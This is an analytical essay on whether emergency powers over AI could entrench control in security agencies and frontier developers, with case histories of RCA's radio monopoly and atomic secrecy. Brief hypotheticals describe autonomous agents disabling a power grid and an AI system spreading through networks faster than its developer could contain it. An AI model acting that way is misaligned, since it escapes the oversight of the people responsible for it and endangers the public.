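# How an AI emergency could entrench power in technology firms and security agencies

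## The argument that emergency powers over AI could become permanent

Many constitutions give officials emergency powers, which let them do in a crisis what ordinary law forbids or subjects to slower approval, such as detaining people without the usual hearing, taking over a factory or ordering a company to hand over its records. Governments defend these powers as necessary for speed, and legislatures tend to grant them on the understanding that they will lapse when the danger passes. Many do, but others outlast the war or attack that led to them, sometimes by decades.

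People who study the risks of advanced AI have applied this old worry to their own subject. An AI emergency here means a crisis that AI systems cause or worsen and that leads a government to use exceptional powers, whether or not it formally declares an emergency. For example, autonomous software agents might disable a power grid, or a terrorist group might design a pathogen with a model's help. In response, the government might give control of the most capable AI systems to its security establishment (the military, the intelligence and internal security agencies, and the officials who direct them) and to a handful of frontier developers (the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability). These researchers worry that nobody could take that control back afterwards.

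No country has reached that condition. The argument combines a historical claim about how governments behave during and after crises with a forecast about what AI will change. A reader can accept the historical claim and still doubt the forecast.

### The five steps

1. An AI emergency happens, or officials become convinced that one is close.
2. The government gives its security agencies exceptional powers over AI, for instance to inspect models before release, to decide who may use them, to classify research or to direct computing capacity.
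3. The resulting controls are so expensive or so secret that only a few firms can meet them.
4. Those firms and the state come to depend on each other. The agencies need the firms' models and engineers, and the firms need the agencies' contracts and licences.
5. Everyone outside the arrangement loses the means of undoing it.

Governments have often gained exceptional powers in emergencies. Posner and Vermeule, two American law professors who are sceptical of much else in the argument, point out in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that in most major American wars Congress and the courts deferred to the executive more than in peacetime. AI would be a new kind of trigger for such powers, and governments have begun to prepare for it. For example, an American executive order of June 2026 uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to identify certain frontier models.

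Governments have restricted a technology to a few organisations before, as with radio in the First World War and atomic energy after the Second. With AI, compliance costs could cause much of this concentration. Suppose that complying with a vetting regime costs $200 million a year (an invented figure). A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend one per cent of it on compliance, while most start-ups would close.

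Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, is a recent and fairly mild example of mutual dependence between firms and agencies. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a study of it by Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March. Six private developers worked with seven federal sub-agencies, and the federal government went on funding vaccine production after the emergency had ended and public use had dropped sharply. Denkyirah and March take this as a sign that the partnerships outlasted their purpose, though they rightly put a question mark in their title. A government may keep buying a vaccine because the virus is still circulating, and Congress can end the purchases by refusing to fund them. The case shows that firms and agencies kept working together after a crisis, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have ended the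 partnerships.

The claim that emergency powers over AI could become impossible to reverse is conjecture. Regimes that were meant to last forever have so far fallen to invasion, revolt, succession disputes or loss of support among the people who served them. The forecast that AI will break this pattern rests mainly on the idea that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every ruler has needed until now.

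The argument also requires all five steps to hold, which makes it much less likely than any single step. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the probability of all five would be about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 33 per cent. Nobody has good estimates for the individual steps, so neither figure is a forecast. The gap between them shows how much the conclusion depends on judgements that the historical record can only partly inform.

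### Persistence and lock-in

Persistence means that an emergency measure outlasts its emergency but a legislature or court can still end it. Lock-in of authority means that nobody can any longer make the holders of a power give it up, whether through elections, courts, legislatures, rivals or refusal to obey. A measure's age is a poor guide to which has occurred, since a parliament may still be able to repeal a fifty-year-old statute, while a three-year-old arrangement could in principle be locked in.

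*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes the strongest version of lock-in in the literature. It argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, people could build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. Such an institution would store many copies of its goals digitally, with error correction, staff itself with AI systems that neither age nor defect, and watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from arming. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes remain likely after it.

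They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their values unchanged than that the information itself would survive. Their argument also requires a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution. A national emergency regime falls well short of that, because foreign states would still surround it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", one of their examples of failed permanence, lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat.

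Lock-in of authority is therefore a more modest notion than the lock-in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, and also a different kind of notion. If a president and two agency heads could abolish an AI control regime tomorrow, but nobody else ever could, the regime would in their terms be stable against everything except those three people's decisions, and the long-run outcome would remain open. Everyone else would have lost the political choice. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also discuss an older definition, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, under which lock-in means that key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. They set it aside because it requires specifying who is trying to make the change. That is easy to specify for emergency powers, where it is everyone except the holders.

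A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the difference between persistence and lock-in. Suppose a legislature must renew each of a large number of emergency powers once a year. With persistence, every renewal has a 10 per cent chance of ending a power, so about 12 per cent of the powers survive twenty renewals (0.9²⁰), and every power ends eventually. With lock-in, the chance of ending starts at 10 per cent and halves at each renewal. The surviving share is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, which settles at about 0.81, so about 81 per cent of the powers never end, even though the legislature votes on them every year.

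In an intermediate case, the chance falls more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of its starting value.

| Renewals faced | Share surviving if the chance of ending stays at 10% | If it falls slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | If it halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 69% | 81% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 59% | 81% |
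| Without limit | 0% | 0% | 81% |

Under the slow decline, every power eventually ends, though half last for more than five centuries. The difference between the two cases is whether the yearly chances of ending add up to a finite total. They add up to 20 per cent when the chance halves each year, but their sum grows without bound under the slow decline. After twenty years, 69 per cent of powers survive under the slow decline and 81 per cent survive when the chance halves, so an observer with a few dozen cases could hardly tell which pattern applied. Long survival alone therefore does not establish lock-in. That also depends on what has been lowering the chance of an ending and whether it will keep doing so.

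Under the halving pattern, only 19 of every hundred powers ever end, ten of them at the first renewal and nearly eight more by the fourth. If emergency powers over AI behaved like this, almost all the opportunity to withdraw them would come in the first few years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar process, in which a dominant group need not be secure at the start because it could achieve a few decades of stability and use them to achieve a few centuries.

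### Higgs and the ratchet effect

The best-known account of why emergency powers might be less likely to end in practice comes from Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the United States government grew in the twentieth century. Higgs describes a ratchet effect, in which government power grows in crises and afterwards falls back only part of the way. He divides an episode into five stages: normal times, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and normal times again. People who cite the ratchet often forget that retrenchment does happen. Higgs claims that power settles above the level it would have reached had the earlier trend continued, and stays above it.

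Higgs defines power as the scope of what officials may decide, for which head-counts and budgets are only a rough proxy. A state that drafts soldiers acquires a new kind of authority, whereas hiring more of them at market wages only makes it larger. An earlier paper, Higgs (1985), *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, offers two hypotheses. The first is that governments in a crisis command resources they could buy because taxes are easy to count and citizens turn against a policy as its visible cost rises, so officials prefer methods whose costs nobody can add up. This applies fairly well to AI, since an order that a developer withhold a model from the public, or reserve computing capacity for an agency, appears in no budget. The second is that people who have lived under wider powers come to regard them as normal, which is a change in ideology.

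*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009), a later summary, explains most clearly how emergency powers persist. Some emergency agencies stay open, and some emergency statutes stay in force. Court decisions from the crisis become precedents for ordinary times. People inside and outside government, whom Higgs calls opportunists, push for expansion at every stage, and then have the posts, contracts or privileges they gained from it to defend. Higgs gives most weight to the change in what the public thinks government ought to do. In the toy model, each of these would make the next renewal a little more likely than the last, because the agency has more staff, its suppliers have more at stake, and fewer voters remember doing without it.

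Later work has extended the scheme to successive crises and to rival governments. Hall and Yonk describe a study of nuclear weapons by Christopher Coyne and Hall, in which two crises, Nazi Germany and later a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, together increased the scale and scope of government. They also describe a two-country version by Yonk and Alec Stamm, based on relations between the United States and China since the 1970s, in which each country's expansion serves as a crisis for the other, making it hard for either to cut back. A series of AI incidents could likewise add new powers to those left over from earlier ones, and if two governments each treated the other's AI programme as the emergency, retrenchment might never happen. However, each study interprets a single history, and both appeared in the journal of the Independent Institute, where both editors of the collection hold fellowships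 and whose contributors share Higgs's suspicion of government growth. The nuclear study also has to account for a partial reversal, the reduction of arsenals from the mid-1960s.

### The objection from Posner and Vermeule

Posner and Vermeule deny that anyone has shown a general ratchet. They argued this in their 2003 article and again in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which defends wide executive discretion in emergencies. They write that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise but prevents them from falling. The political forces that passed a measure could presumably repeal it once they no longer wanted it. They also think the theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent, presumably because citizens who could see that a power would stick would refuse it or attach conditions.

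Executive power has grown, but Posner and Vermeule find long-term technological and demographic change a more plausible cause than a series of emergencies, and they note that individual rights may have expanded over the same period. Some figures that Hall and Yonk give in support of the ratchet fit this explanation at least as well. Federal employment in the United States rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, while the population more than doubled. State government employment rose from 1.1 million to 5.4 million between 1955 and 2024, and local government employment from 3.5 million to nearly 15 million. Wars and national emergencies are mostly federal responsibilities, so a ratchet that worked through staffing should appear first in federal employment. Higgs could fairly answer that head-counts measure government's size and his claim is about its scope, but the theory would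 then depend on something much harder to measure.

Posner and Vermeule (2004) argue in *Emergencies and Political Change* that even if ratchets exist, they need not be bad. They credit the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves and the constitutional amendments that followed, and the Great Depression with social security and labour regulation. These changes persisted, and few people want them reversed. The examples seriously weaken any argument that treats persistence as harmful in itself. They do less to answer the fear of lock-in, because voters and legislatures kept the power to amend social security and have used it many times.

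Reviews of the book were mixed. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, published a review that calls Posner and Vermeule's arguments against the ratchet cogent but also accuses them of a certain sleight of hand. Cole (2008), in *No Reason to Believe*, objects to the deference they recommend. He argues that because the public relies on the executive for its security, it should doubt that the executive will give liberty its due weight, and that judges have to supply the balance. His objection concerns the quality of decisions during an emergency, so it would hold even if every measure expired on time.

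Higgs seems to have the stronger argument about the missing mechanism, at least for some kinds of power. Repeal needs a fresh majority and often has to survive a veto. The people who gain from a measure are few and organised, while those it burdens are many and may not know of it, particularly if it is secret. This is a reason to expect ratchets where beneficiaries are concentrated and burdens are hidden, but it doesn't establish a general law of government growth. AI controls of the kind in the five steps would fit those conditions closely.

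Better evidence could settle more of the dispute. The literature on the ratchet mostly studies measures that lasted. A fair test would start from a complete list of the emergency measures adopted in some set of crises, including those that lapsed quietly, and check whether a measure's chance of ending falls as it ages. A falling chance would not by itself prove a ratchet. If half of all emergency powers had a 20 per cent chance of ending each year and the other half 2 per cent, the average among the survivors would drop from 11 per cent to little more than 2 within twenty years, although no single power had become harder to end. Finding a true ratchet would require comparing similar powers that differ in who benefits from them, or similar countries of which only one had the crisis. If powers with organised beneficiaries outlast otherwise similar powers without them, Higgs is right about the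 mechanism. If countries that escaped the crisis end up with the same powers anyway, the cause is the long-term trends that Posner and Vermeule point to. Such tests may not be practical. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an article on how terrorism can lead to democratic decline, leaves open whether quantitative tests are feasible for its own question and argues that tracing plausible causal pathways is worthwhile either way. Because AI offers no completed cases, tracing such pathways is most of what anyone can do there.

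### The danger of too little power

A government can also fail by having too little authority. If an AI system were helping someone release a pathogen, or spreading through networks faster than its developer could contain it, officials who had to wait for a new statute might act too late. Vermeule (2008) argues that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and that some increase is usually right, so the test should be whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. By that standard, refusing to grant any new power is as much a mistake as granting unlimited power.

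Speed makes this harder with AI than with most dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological change into less than a decade, while legislatures and agencies work no faster than before. They note that during the pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of a vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the law requires fifteen days' public notice. But they also quote Robert Kennedy's recollection that the United States would have taken a far riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours. Together, these examples are a reason to decide on emergency powers and their limits beforehand, when there is time to argue. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves want institutions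 in place early to prevent a concentration of power that would be hard to reverse, and they list a takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI among the dangers to prepare for.

An attack and the response to it can both damage the whole political system. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* criticises national security lawyers for commonly assuming that only the attack can. It is easy to make the same mistake about an AI emergency, by treating the catastrophe as the larger risk and the emergency powers as a limited harm.

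Some AI dangers may not pass. Once people have copied the trained parameters of a dangerous model, no government can be sure of recalling every copy, and a capability that only one laboratory has this year may be widely available a few years later. A control adopted against such a danger would have no natural end date, and keeping it might be entirely justified. The officials with access to the classified tests would be best placed to judge whether the danger continued, and many of them would work for the agencies that held the emergency powers.

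## Radio in the United States, 1917–1932: wartime control and a private monopoly

In 1919 the US Navy helped create the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which then dominated American radio for more than a decade. The Navy had first wanted a monopoly for itself, and most of its officials turned to a private company only after Congress refused.

At the time, radio mostly carried Morse code between ships, ports and continents. The Navy was the largest American user. American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company, was the only important American operating company, and naval officials disliked depending on a foreign firm.

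### The Navy takes over the stations

President Wilson ordered the takeover of radio stations on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War. *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) gave the Navy exclusive control of every station it needed for its own communications and allowed it to close the rest. The order had no expiry date. It rested on a 1912 statute that allowed such seizures in time of war, public peril or disaster, so its only time limit was the return of peace. The Navy already ran 55 stations and took over 59 commercial ones, according to the archive's notes to *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), an unsent letter.

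In that letter Daniels calls radio "a natural Government monopoly" and proposes that the government run most stations in peace as well as war. He argued mainly that transmitters interfere with each other, so nobody can communicate reliably unless somebody controls them all. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, a chapter of a retired captain's history of naval communications, reports that in December 1916, before the emergency, Daniels asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and license no more. The war gave him a chance to pursue a policy he already favoured, as Higgs expects officials to do in a crisis.

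Daniels also used the war to buy stations outright, which meant the Navy could keep them after wartime seizures lapsed. In May 1918 the Navy paid $1.6 million for the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company, a Californian firm, and it also bought American Marconi's coastal stations. The magazine Radio Broadcast later noted that these purchases left the government owning practically every shore station on American territory except Marconi's high-power transoceanic ones.

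The war also broke a deadlock over patents, though only for the government's own orders. As Howeth (1963) explains in *The Navy and the Patent Situation*, a 1916 court ruling had left American Marconi and the inventor Lee de Forest each unable to make the three-element vacuum tube, which amplifies weak signals, without the other's consent. Manufacturers supplied the Navy with infringing equipment anyway, because lower courts had held that patent owners could seek compensation only from the government. When the Supreme Court reversed this in March 1918, the manufacturers threatened to stop production. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy, promised De Forest's company in writing that the government would accept some of the liability. In July Congress passed a law requiring patent owners to seek compensation from the United States instead of suing the manufacturer.

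Patent owners thus lost their veto but kept a right to payment. A government board later recommended about $2.9 million in awards, roughly 7 per cent of what the government had spent on the equipment. Congress declined to appropriate the money, and the Court of Claims eventually settled nearly all the cases. The arrangement was fairly careful for a wartime measure, but it did not cover anything companies sold to private customers, so the deadlock returned once military orders stopped.

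### Congress refuses a naval monopoly

After the armistice, Daniels asked Congress to make naval control permanent. *Government Control of Radio Communication* (1918) records five days of testimony before a House committee that December. One member, George Edmonds of Pennsylvania, accused Daniels of spending public money on the stations after the committee had declined to authorise their purchase. American Marconi organised the opposition, and the Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses. On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill. Daniels asked again in July, without success.

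The government returned the seized stations to their owners on 1 March 1920, nearly sixteen months after the armistice, but the Navy kept one minor power. In June 1920, according to Howeth, Congress allowed naval stations to carry private messages for two years in places without adequate commercial service. Congress extended the permission in 1922 and 1925, each time with a fixed end date, and made it permanent in 1927. Few people can have minded, since these places had no good alternative.

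### The alternator and the founding of RCA

Most naval officials other than Daniels now favoured a strong private company under American control. The Alexanderson alternator gave them a chance to create one. This large rotating machine, made by General Electric, produced continuous radio waves powerful enough to cross an ocean, and was the best transmitter of its kind. British Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 alternators, and then another $1 million towards development costs.

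*The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth 1963) describes in detail what followed. Commander Stanford Hooper, a naval radio officer, warned Daniels about the sale, and the Navy asked General Electric to wait. On 7 and 8 April 1919 Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the new director of naval communications, met the company's directors in New York. Bullard argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications, and that there should be an American monopoly instead. The directors replied that they owed it to their shareholders to recover the cost of the machine and that no American company could afford to buy it. After further appeals to their patriotism, they voted to end the sale negotiations.

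The officers persuaded General Electric without a legal order. It helped that the company wanted to stay on good terms with the government, as Owen Young, the director who led its side, told American Marconi's general manager the following month. Wilson's part in the approach is less certain. Bullard told Young privately that the President wanted American control of radio, and Wilson's physician testified in 1929 that the President had spoken of a message for Young. By then both Wilson and Bullard were dead, and the fullest accounts come from Young's recollections in 1937 and 1944. In an internal memorandum written two months after the meetings and quoted by the trade association CTA, Young said the naval officers had suggested an American-owned radio company.

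General Electric had now spent more than $1 million on a machine with no buyer. By the end of May, it and the Navy had drafted a charter for a new company. Under it, the Navy would urge Congress to give the company a monopoly of long-distance radio, and a senior naval officer would attend its board meetings. Daniels accepted that he had the authority to sign but hesitated, because the agreement appeared to create a monopoly and he wanted to consult the Cabinet and Congress. General Electric went ahead without him. It bought out the British shareholders in American Marconi, who feared that Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations anyway, and incorporated RCA in October 1919.

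RCA took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff. RCA's articles of incorporation required every director to be an American citizen, limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting stock, and permitted the government to take part in the company's affairs. In January 1920, at RCA's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at board meetings. Bullard attended 29 of the 32. Both he and Hooper turned down jobs with the company, and there is no sign that either acted for private gain. Bullard later wrote that he was proud to have helped build such strong control of radio.

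### How the patent pool kept rivals out

RCA could not build a complete radio system with only General Electric's and Marconi's patents, and no one else could build one with the patents they held. In January 1920 the Navy wrote to General Electric and the telephone company AT&T, which owned De Forest's tube patents, asking them to reach an agreement for the good of the public. The Navy's strongest argument was safety at sea, because ships with the new continuous-wave sets needed vacuum tubes to hear each other's distress calls.

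The two companies signed a cross-licence that July, allowing each to use the other's radio patents, and divided the field into telegraphy and telephony. AT&T also bought $2.5 million of RCA stock. The United Fruit Company, which ran ships to Latin America and had its own radio patents, joined in March 1921. Westinghouse, General Electric's main rival, had bought the patents of the inventor Edwin Armstrong to strengthen its position, and joined in June. General Electric would make 60 percent of the radio equipment and Westinghouse 40 percent, and RCA would sell it. By then RCA had rights to more than 2,000 patents.

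Before the pool, each of the main patent holders could block all the others. The pool let members use one another's patents, but an outsider still lacked the rights to make a complete set. For example, for more than two years General Electric was the only company that could legally make the three-element vacuum tube for public sale, and RCA was its only seller. RCA refused to supply tubes to competing radio companies, and it supplied shipowners only if they bought or leased its equipment or paid for its maintenance service. A rival could therefore offer a shipowner a good transmitter but not the tubes for a modern receiver. Howeth adds that RCA meant to use the income from ships to pay for a complete chain of coastal stations.

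In 1922 RCA agreed to supply competing ship stations, but on terms so strict that Howeth doubts any company could have accepted them and survived for long. By then the main market had moved to broadcasting. Americans bought about 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, and RCA could not meet the demand. Seventeen companies held licences from Armstrong that predated his sale to Westinghouse, which let them make receivers without the vacuum tubes. Their customers could buy the tubes separately because RCA sold them to amateurs. In May 1923 RCA sued one of the seventeen, A. H. Grebe, arguing that a set made to take such tubes infringed the tube patents. According to a Federal Trade Commission report quoted in Radio Broadcast, a decision for RCA would "prevent all competition in the sale of complete sets".

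Transoceanic radio needed a partner at the other end, and RCA had signed agreements with foreign governments and companies before anyone else could. When the head of Westinghouse's new radio company sailed to Europe in 1920 to arrange similar agreements, he found that Young had already secured almost all the traffic. This was one reason Westinghouse joined the pool.

### The Navy changes its mind

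The Navy soon regretted much of this. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young that a few people at RCA were determined to monopolise radio equipment. Young asked for patience. In April 1921 the Navy's engineering bureau warned General Electric and AT&T that their agreement might appear to be "furthering a monopoly rather than breaking it". The Navy could no longer buy the modern equipment it needed through competitive bidding, because no outside company had enough patents to make it.

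The Navy and RCA had a more serious dispute over China. The Navy had returned the Federal Telegraph Company's patents so that Federal could build stations there and compete with RCA. Young objected, and wrote to the Secretary of the Navy in December 1921 that he knew of no department with exclusive authority over radio. That same month, Hooper told an American delegate to the Washington disarmament conference that monopoly was a very bad thing. But less than a year later, RCA owned 70 per cent of the company that was to build the Chinese stations. Bullard's seat gave the Navy a voice at RCA but no control over its commercial policy.

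Howeth sympathizes with the Navy and blames former Marconi managers for RCA's conduct. The letters he quotes support the complaint about tubes well enough, but they give less reason to blame one group of managers, since the patent pool made the same policy profitable for whoever ran the company.

### From investigation to consent decree

In *Radio patents* (White, 1923), a House committee asked in February 1923 for an investigation, and the House passed the resolution in March. The Federal Trade Commission reported in December that RCA had a virtual monopoly of international radio and controlled every high-power station that the government did not own. The commission left it to the House to decide whether anyone had broken the antitrust laws. Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*, a short article on the findings, pointed out that part of the problem was already easing without government action, because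 a key tube patent had expired in 1922 and several companies were now selling tubes to the public.

The commission then issued a complaint against RCA and seven other companies. Time's *Radio Monopoly?* summarised the charge as trying to keep control of the industry after the existing patents ran out. The companies answered that the government had asked for the arrangement. In *A Short History of Radio*, a newspaper item on the dispute, General Electric's president says his company "was induced to take the lead" in freeing American radio from foreign control. RCA's pamphlet *Why America Leads In Radio* (1924) attributes the company's creation to "the urgent call of Government officials". Both claims were largely true, though the Navy had never asked RCA to withhold tubes from competing ships.

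In 1927 RCA began to license other reputable manufacturers, and in 1928 the commission dismissed its complaint. According to Time, 34 makers of receivers and 14 makers of tubes eventually paid royalties to use the pooled patents. This was a considerable improvement, but the pool's members still owned shares in RCA and had divided the field among themselves.

The Justice Department sued in 1930, and the case ended in a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. Time's *Big Pool Punned* reports that the defendants settled to avoid a long and costly trial while insisting they had broken no law. The federal court in Delaware entered the decree, *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), on 21 November. It required General Electric and Westinghouse to give up half their common stock in RCA within three months and the rest of their holdings within three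 years. Their officers had to leave RCA's board within ten days, with up to five months' grace for Young and one other. The decree also barred the companies from treating the patent licences in eight agreements as exclusive, and from enforcing any clause that kept one of them out of another's business. The court dismissed the case against AT&T the same day. It heard no evidence and did not rule on whether the pool was illegal.

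The decree separated RCA from its parents but did not break up RCA itself. RCA kept its patents, its broadcasting subsidiary NBC and its foreign agreements, which the court set aside for two and a half years of renegotiation. EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure* credits the settlement with letting new competitors into the market and allowing RCA to expand its manufacturing. In *A Quarter-Century of Radio Progress* (RCA, 1944), the company claimed more than 50 direct circuits to foreign countries. The Justice Department sued RCA again in the 1950s, and Time reports that RCA settled by agreeing to make at least 12,000 existing patents available royalty-free. The 1932 decree stayed in force until October 1985, when a court ended it in *United States v. Radio Corp. of America, et al* (1985).

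### The telephone system, 1918–1919

The government also took over most of the country's wire communications during the war (*Documents in American Telecommunications Policy*, Arno, 1977). The Post Office ran the telephones for about a year from the summer of 1918. In July 1919, while the Navy still controlled radio, Wilson approved an act of Congress that returned the telephone, telegraph and cable systems to their owners.

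AT&T was still privately owned when government control ended, and within a year it was strong enough to buy into RCA and secure the telephone side of radio for itself. Government control probably contributed little to its position in radio, because AT&T had bought De Forest's tube patent in 1917, before the Post Office took over. The takeover also hadn't created a new company that would need to be dismantled, so Congress only had to return the property to its existing owner.

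### How much the emergency explains

RCA was a substitute for the public monopoly that Congress had refused, but it served only part of the Navy's purpose. It kept American radio out of British control, which was Bullard's and Hooper's main concern. It did not give the Navy control of radio policy, and the Navy ended up short of suppliers.

The war's contribution to the monopoly is also easy to overstate. Howeth thinks that without the war, the Marconi company would most probably have gone on to dominate radio worldwide. The patent deadlock began before the United States entered the war, and some kind of patent pool was the obvious way out. This fits Posner and Vermeule's view that long-term technological change often explains what people attribute to emergencies. Radio was heavily concentrated before the crisis, as frontier AI development is now, and the crisis may mainly have changed who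 held the monopoly.

An expiry date on Wilson's 1917 order would not have prevented RCA's creation, because the officers who stopped the alternator sale used no emergency power to do it. The monopoly was reversible for several reasons. Its patents would expire, the Navy had turned against the company, and the Justice Department was free to sue. The broadcasting boom also gave hundreds of thousands of households a reason to care about the price of a vacuum tube, so voters began to notice a cost that had previously fallen on a few shipowners. Even so, the decree came thirteen years after RCA's founding and nearly ten years after the House requested an investigation.

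Congress's refusal and Daniels's hesitation mattered here too. Under the draft charter of May 1919, the Navy would have asked Congress to grant RCA its monopoly by law. If Congress had agreed, the Justice Department could hardly have sued RCA in 1930 for holding a monopoly granted by statute, and ending it would probably have required a new act of Congress.

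## The atomic bomb, 1942–1979: a wartime secret becomes a permanent institution

Congress refused the Navy a peacetime monopoly on radio in 1919. In 1946 it gave a civilian commission a far stricter monopoly on atomic energy, under a law with no expiry date. Over the next three decades Congress let private companies into the industry and abolished both the commission and its own atomic energy committee. But it has never repealed the rule that makes information about nuclear weapons secret until the government releases it, and it has never required the president to get anyone's agreement before ordering a nuclear strike.

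### Secrecy during the war

Scientists began restricting publication well before the Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard started urging colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission in case Germany used them, and by June 1940 a committee of scientists was vetting papers for the journals. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter on the history of atomic secrecy, gives an example of the effect. American physicists withheld their finding that graphite works well in a reactor, while German scientists got the measurement wrong and ignored graphite for the rest of the war.

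The Army took over the project in June 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, enforced strict compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what their own task required. For the first time, the government applied these controls to many employees of private companies and universities. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalisation had stopped American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Without that delay, he thought, the country would most likely have had the weapon before the invasion of Europe.

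Groves may also have valued secrecy because it kept other officials out of his way. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled saying in 1950 that nobody could set up a second Manhattan Project in peacetime, because only a war allowed the secrecy needed to avoid interference. This is one man's recollection, published in 1987, but it fits Higgs's point that officials in a crisis prefer methods whose costs outsiders cannot see.

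### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

War Department lawyers drafted a bill for peacetime control in the last weeks of the war. It reached Congress in October 1945 as the May–Johnson bill, with President Truman's support. A commission of military and civilian experts would have controlled all atomic energy, and people who broke its secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). Groves and two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, testified that such sweeping powers were necessary (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Many of the project's scientists disagreed and lobbied effectively against the bill. By the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support.

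Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. It proposed a fully civilian commission and left basic science open, restricting only "related technical information". Groves opposed it, partly because it put atomic weapons in civilian custody. The senators working on the bill could not find a clear line between basic science and technical information.

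In February 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves had leaked the story himself, according to *Liminal 1946*, a historian's account of that year (Wellerstein, 2013). He was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. In April the Senate committee gave the military an official liaison committee and added the secrecy clause described below. The House then added FBI investigations of everyone with access to secret data and raised the maximum penalty to death. By the time of the vote, few legislators still argued for more openness. Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

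The scientists therefore got their way on who should control atomic energy, but not on information. Congress wrote the harshest provisions after the war had ended, so the spy scare contributed at least as much to them as the war did.

### State ownership and private contractors

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the new Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of every American plant that could make enough fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) for a bomb. It also gave the commission all the fissionable material in the country and revoked patents on weapons and on producing the material. The government owed compensation to the previous owners of the plants, material and patents, but there were few of them because the Army already owned nearly everything.

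Congress allowed the commission to hire contractors to run its plants, and it mostly did. The University of California continued to manage the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and General Electric, one of the companies behind RCA, took over the plutonium works at Hanford from DuPont in 1946. The Act required the commission to refuse a licence for civilian use, or attach conditions to it, if the licence might foster a monopoly. But the commission could award production contracts without advertising for bids if it certified that national security required this. Contractors also had to accept inspections and FBI checks on staff who handled secret data, so a firm that had already done the work had a large advantage over a newcomer.

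Congress expected to revise the law, and wrote in its opening section that any legislation on atomic energy "will necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". The only provision with a built-in end was a ban on exchanging information about industrial uses with other countries, which was to last until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Such safeguards were a real possibility in 1946. An American report that March had proposed a United Nations authority to control the world's uranium and inspect the plants that used it. By September the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, had told Truman that no agreement was in sight, because the Soviet Union would not accept inspection and the United States would not disarm first. Congress never made the declaration, and instead relaxed the ban through later laws. The condition was a poor way to end an emergency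 measure because it depended on a rival government's consent.

### Restricted data

The 1946 Act makes atomic data secret as soon as it exists, whereas ordinary classification begins when an official decides that a document is sensitive and marks it. The Act defines "restricted data" as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with all data on producing fissionable material or using it for power. The data stays secret unless the commission decides that it can safely publish it.

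The definition covers private data as well as the government's. If a chemist at a private company thought of a better way to enrich uranium, her notes were restricted data even before any official knew about them, and the Act gave her sixty days to report the invention to the commission. People later called such information "born secret". Wellerstein thinks this was partly an accident of drafting, since the clause was the last of several awkward attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy without making information inherently secret.

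The criminal penalties were narrower than the definition of restricted data. Passing on such data was a crime only if the person intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way. This gave some protection to the careless and the innocent, but little to an author who understood what a bomb design was for.

### The president's sole authority

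In 1947 the National Security Act brought the armed services under a single secretary of defence and created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council, which advises the president. The act, which also had no expiry date, gave the United States a permanent peacetime security establishment. Neither this law nor the Atomic Energy Act settled who could order a nuclear attack.

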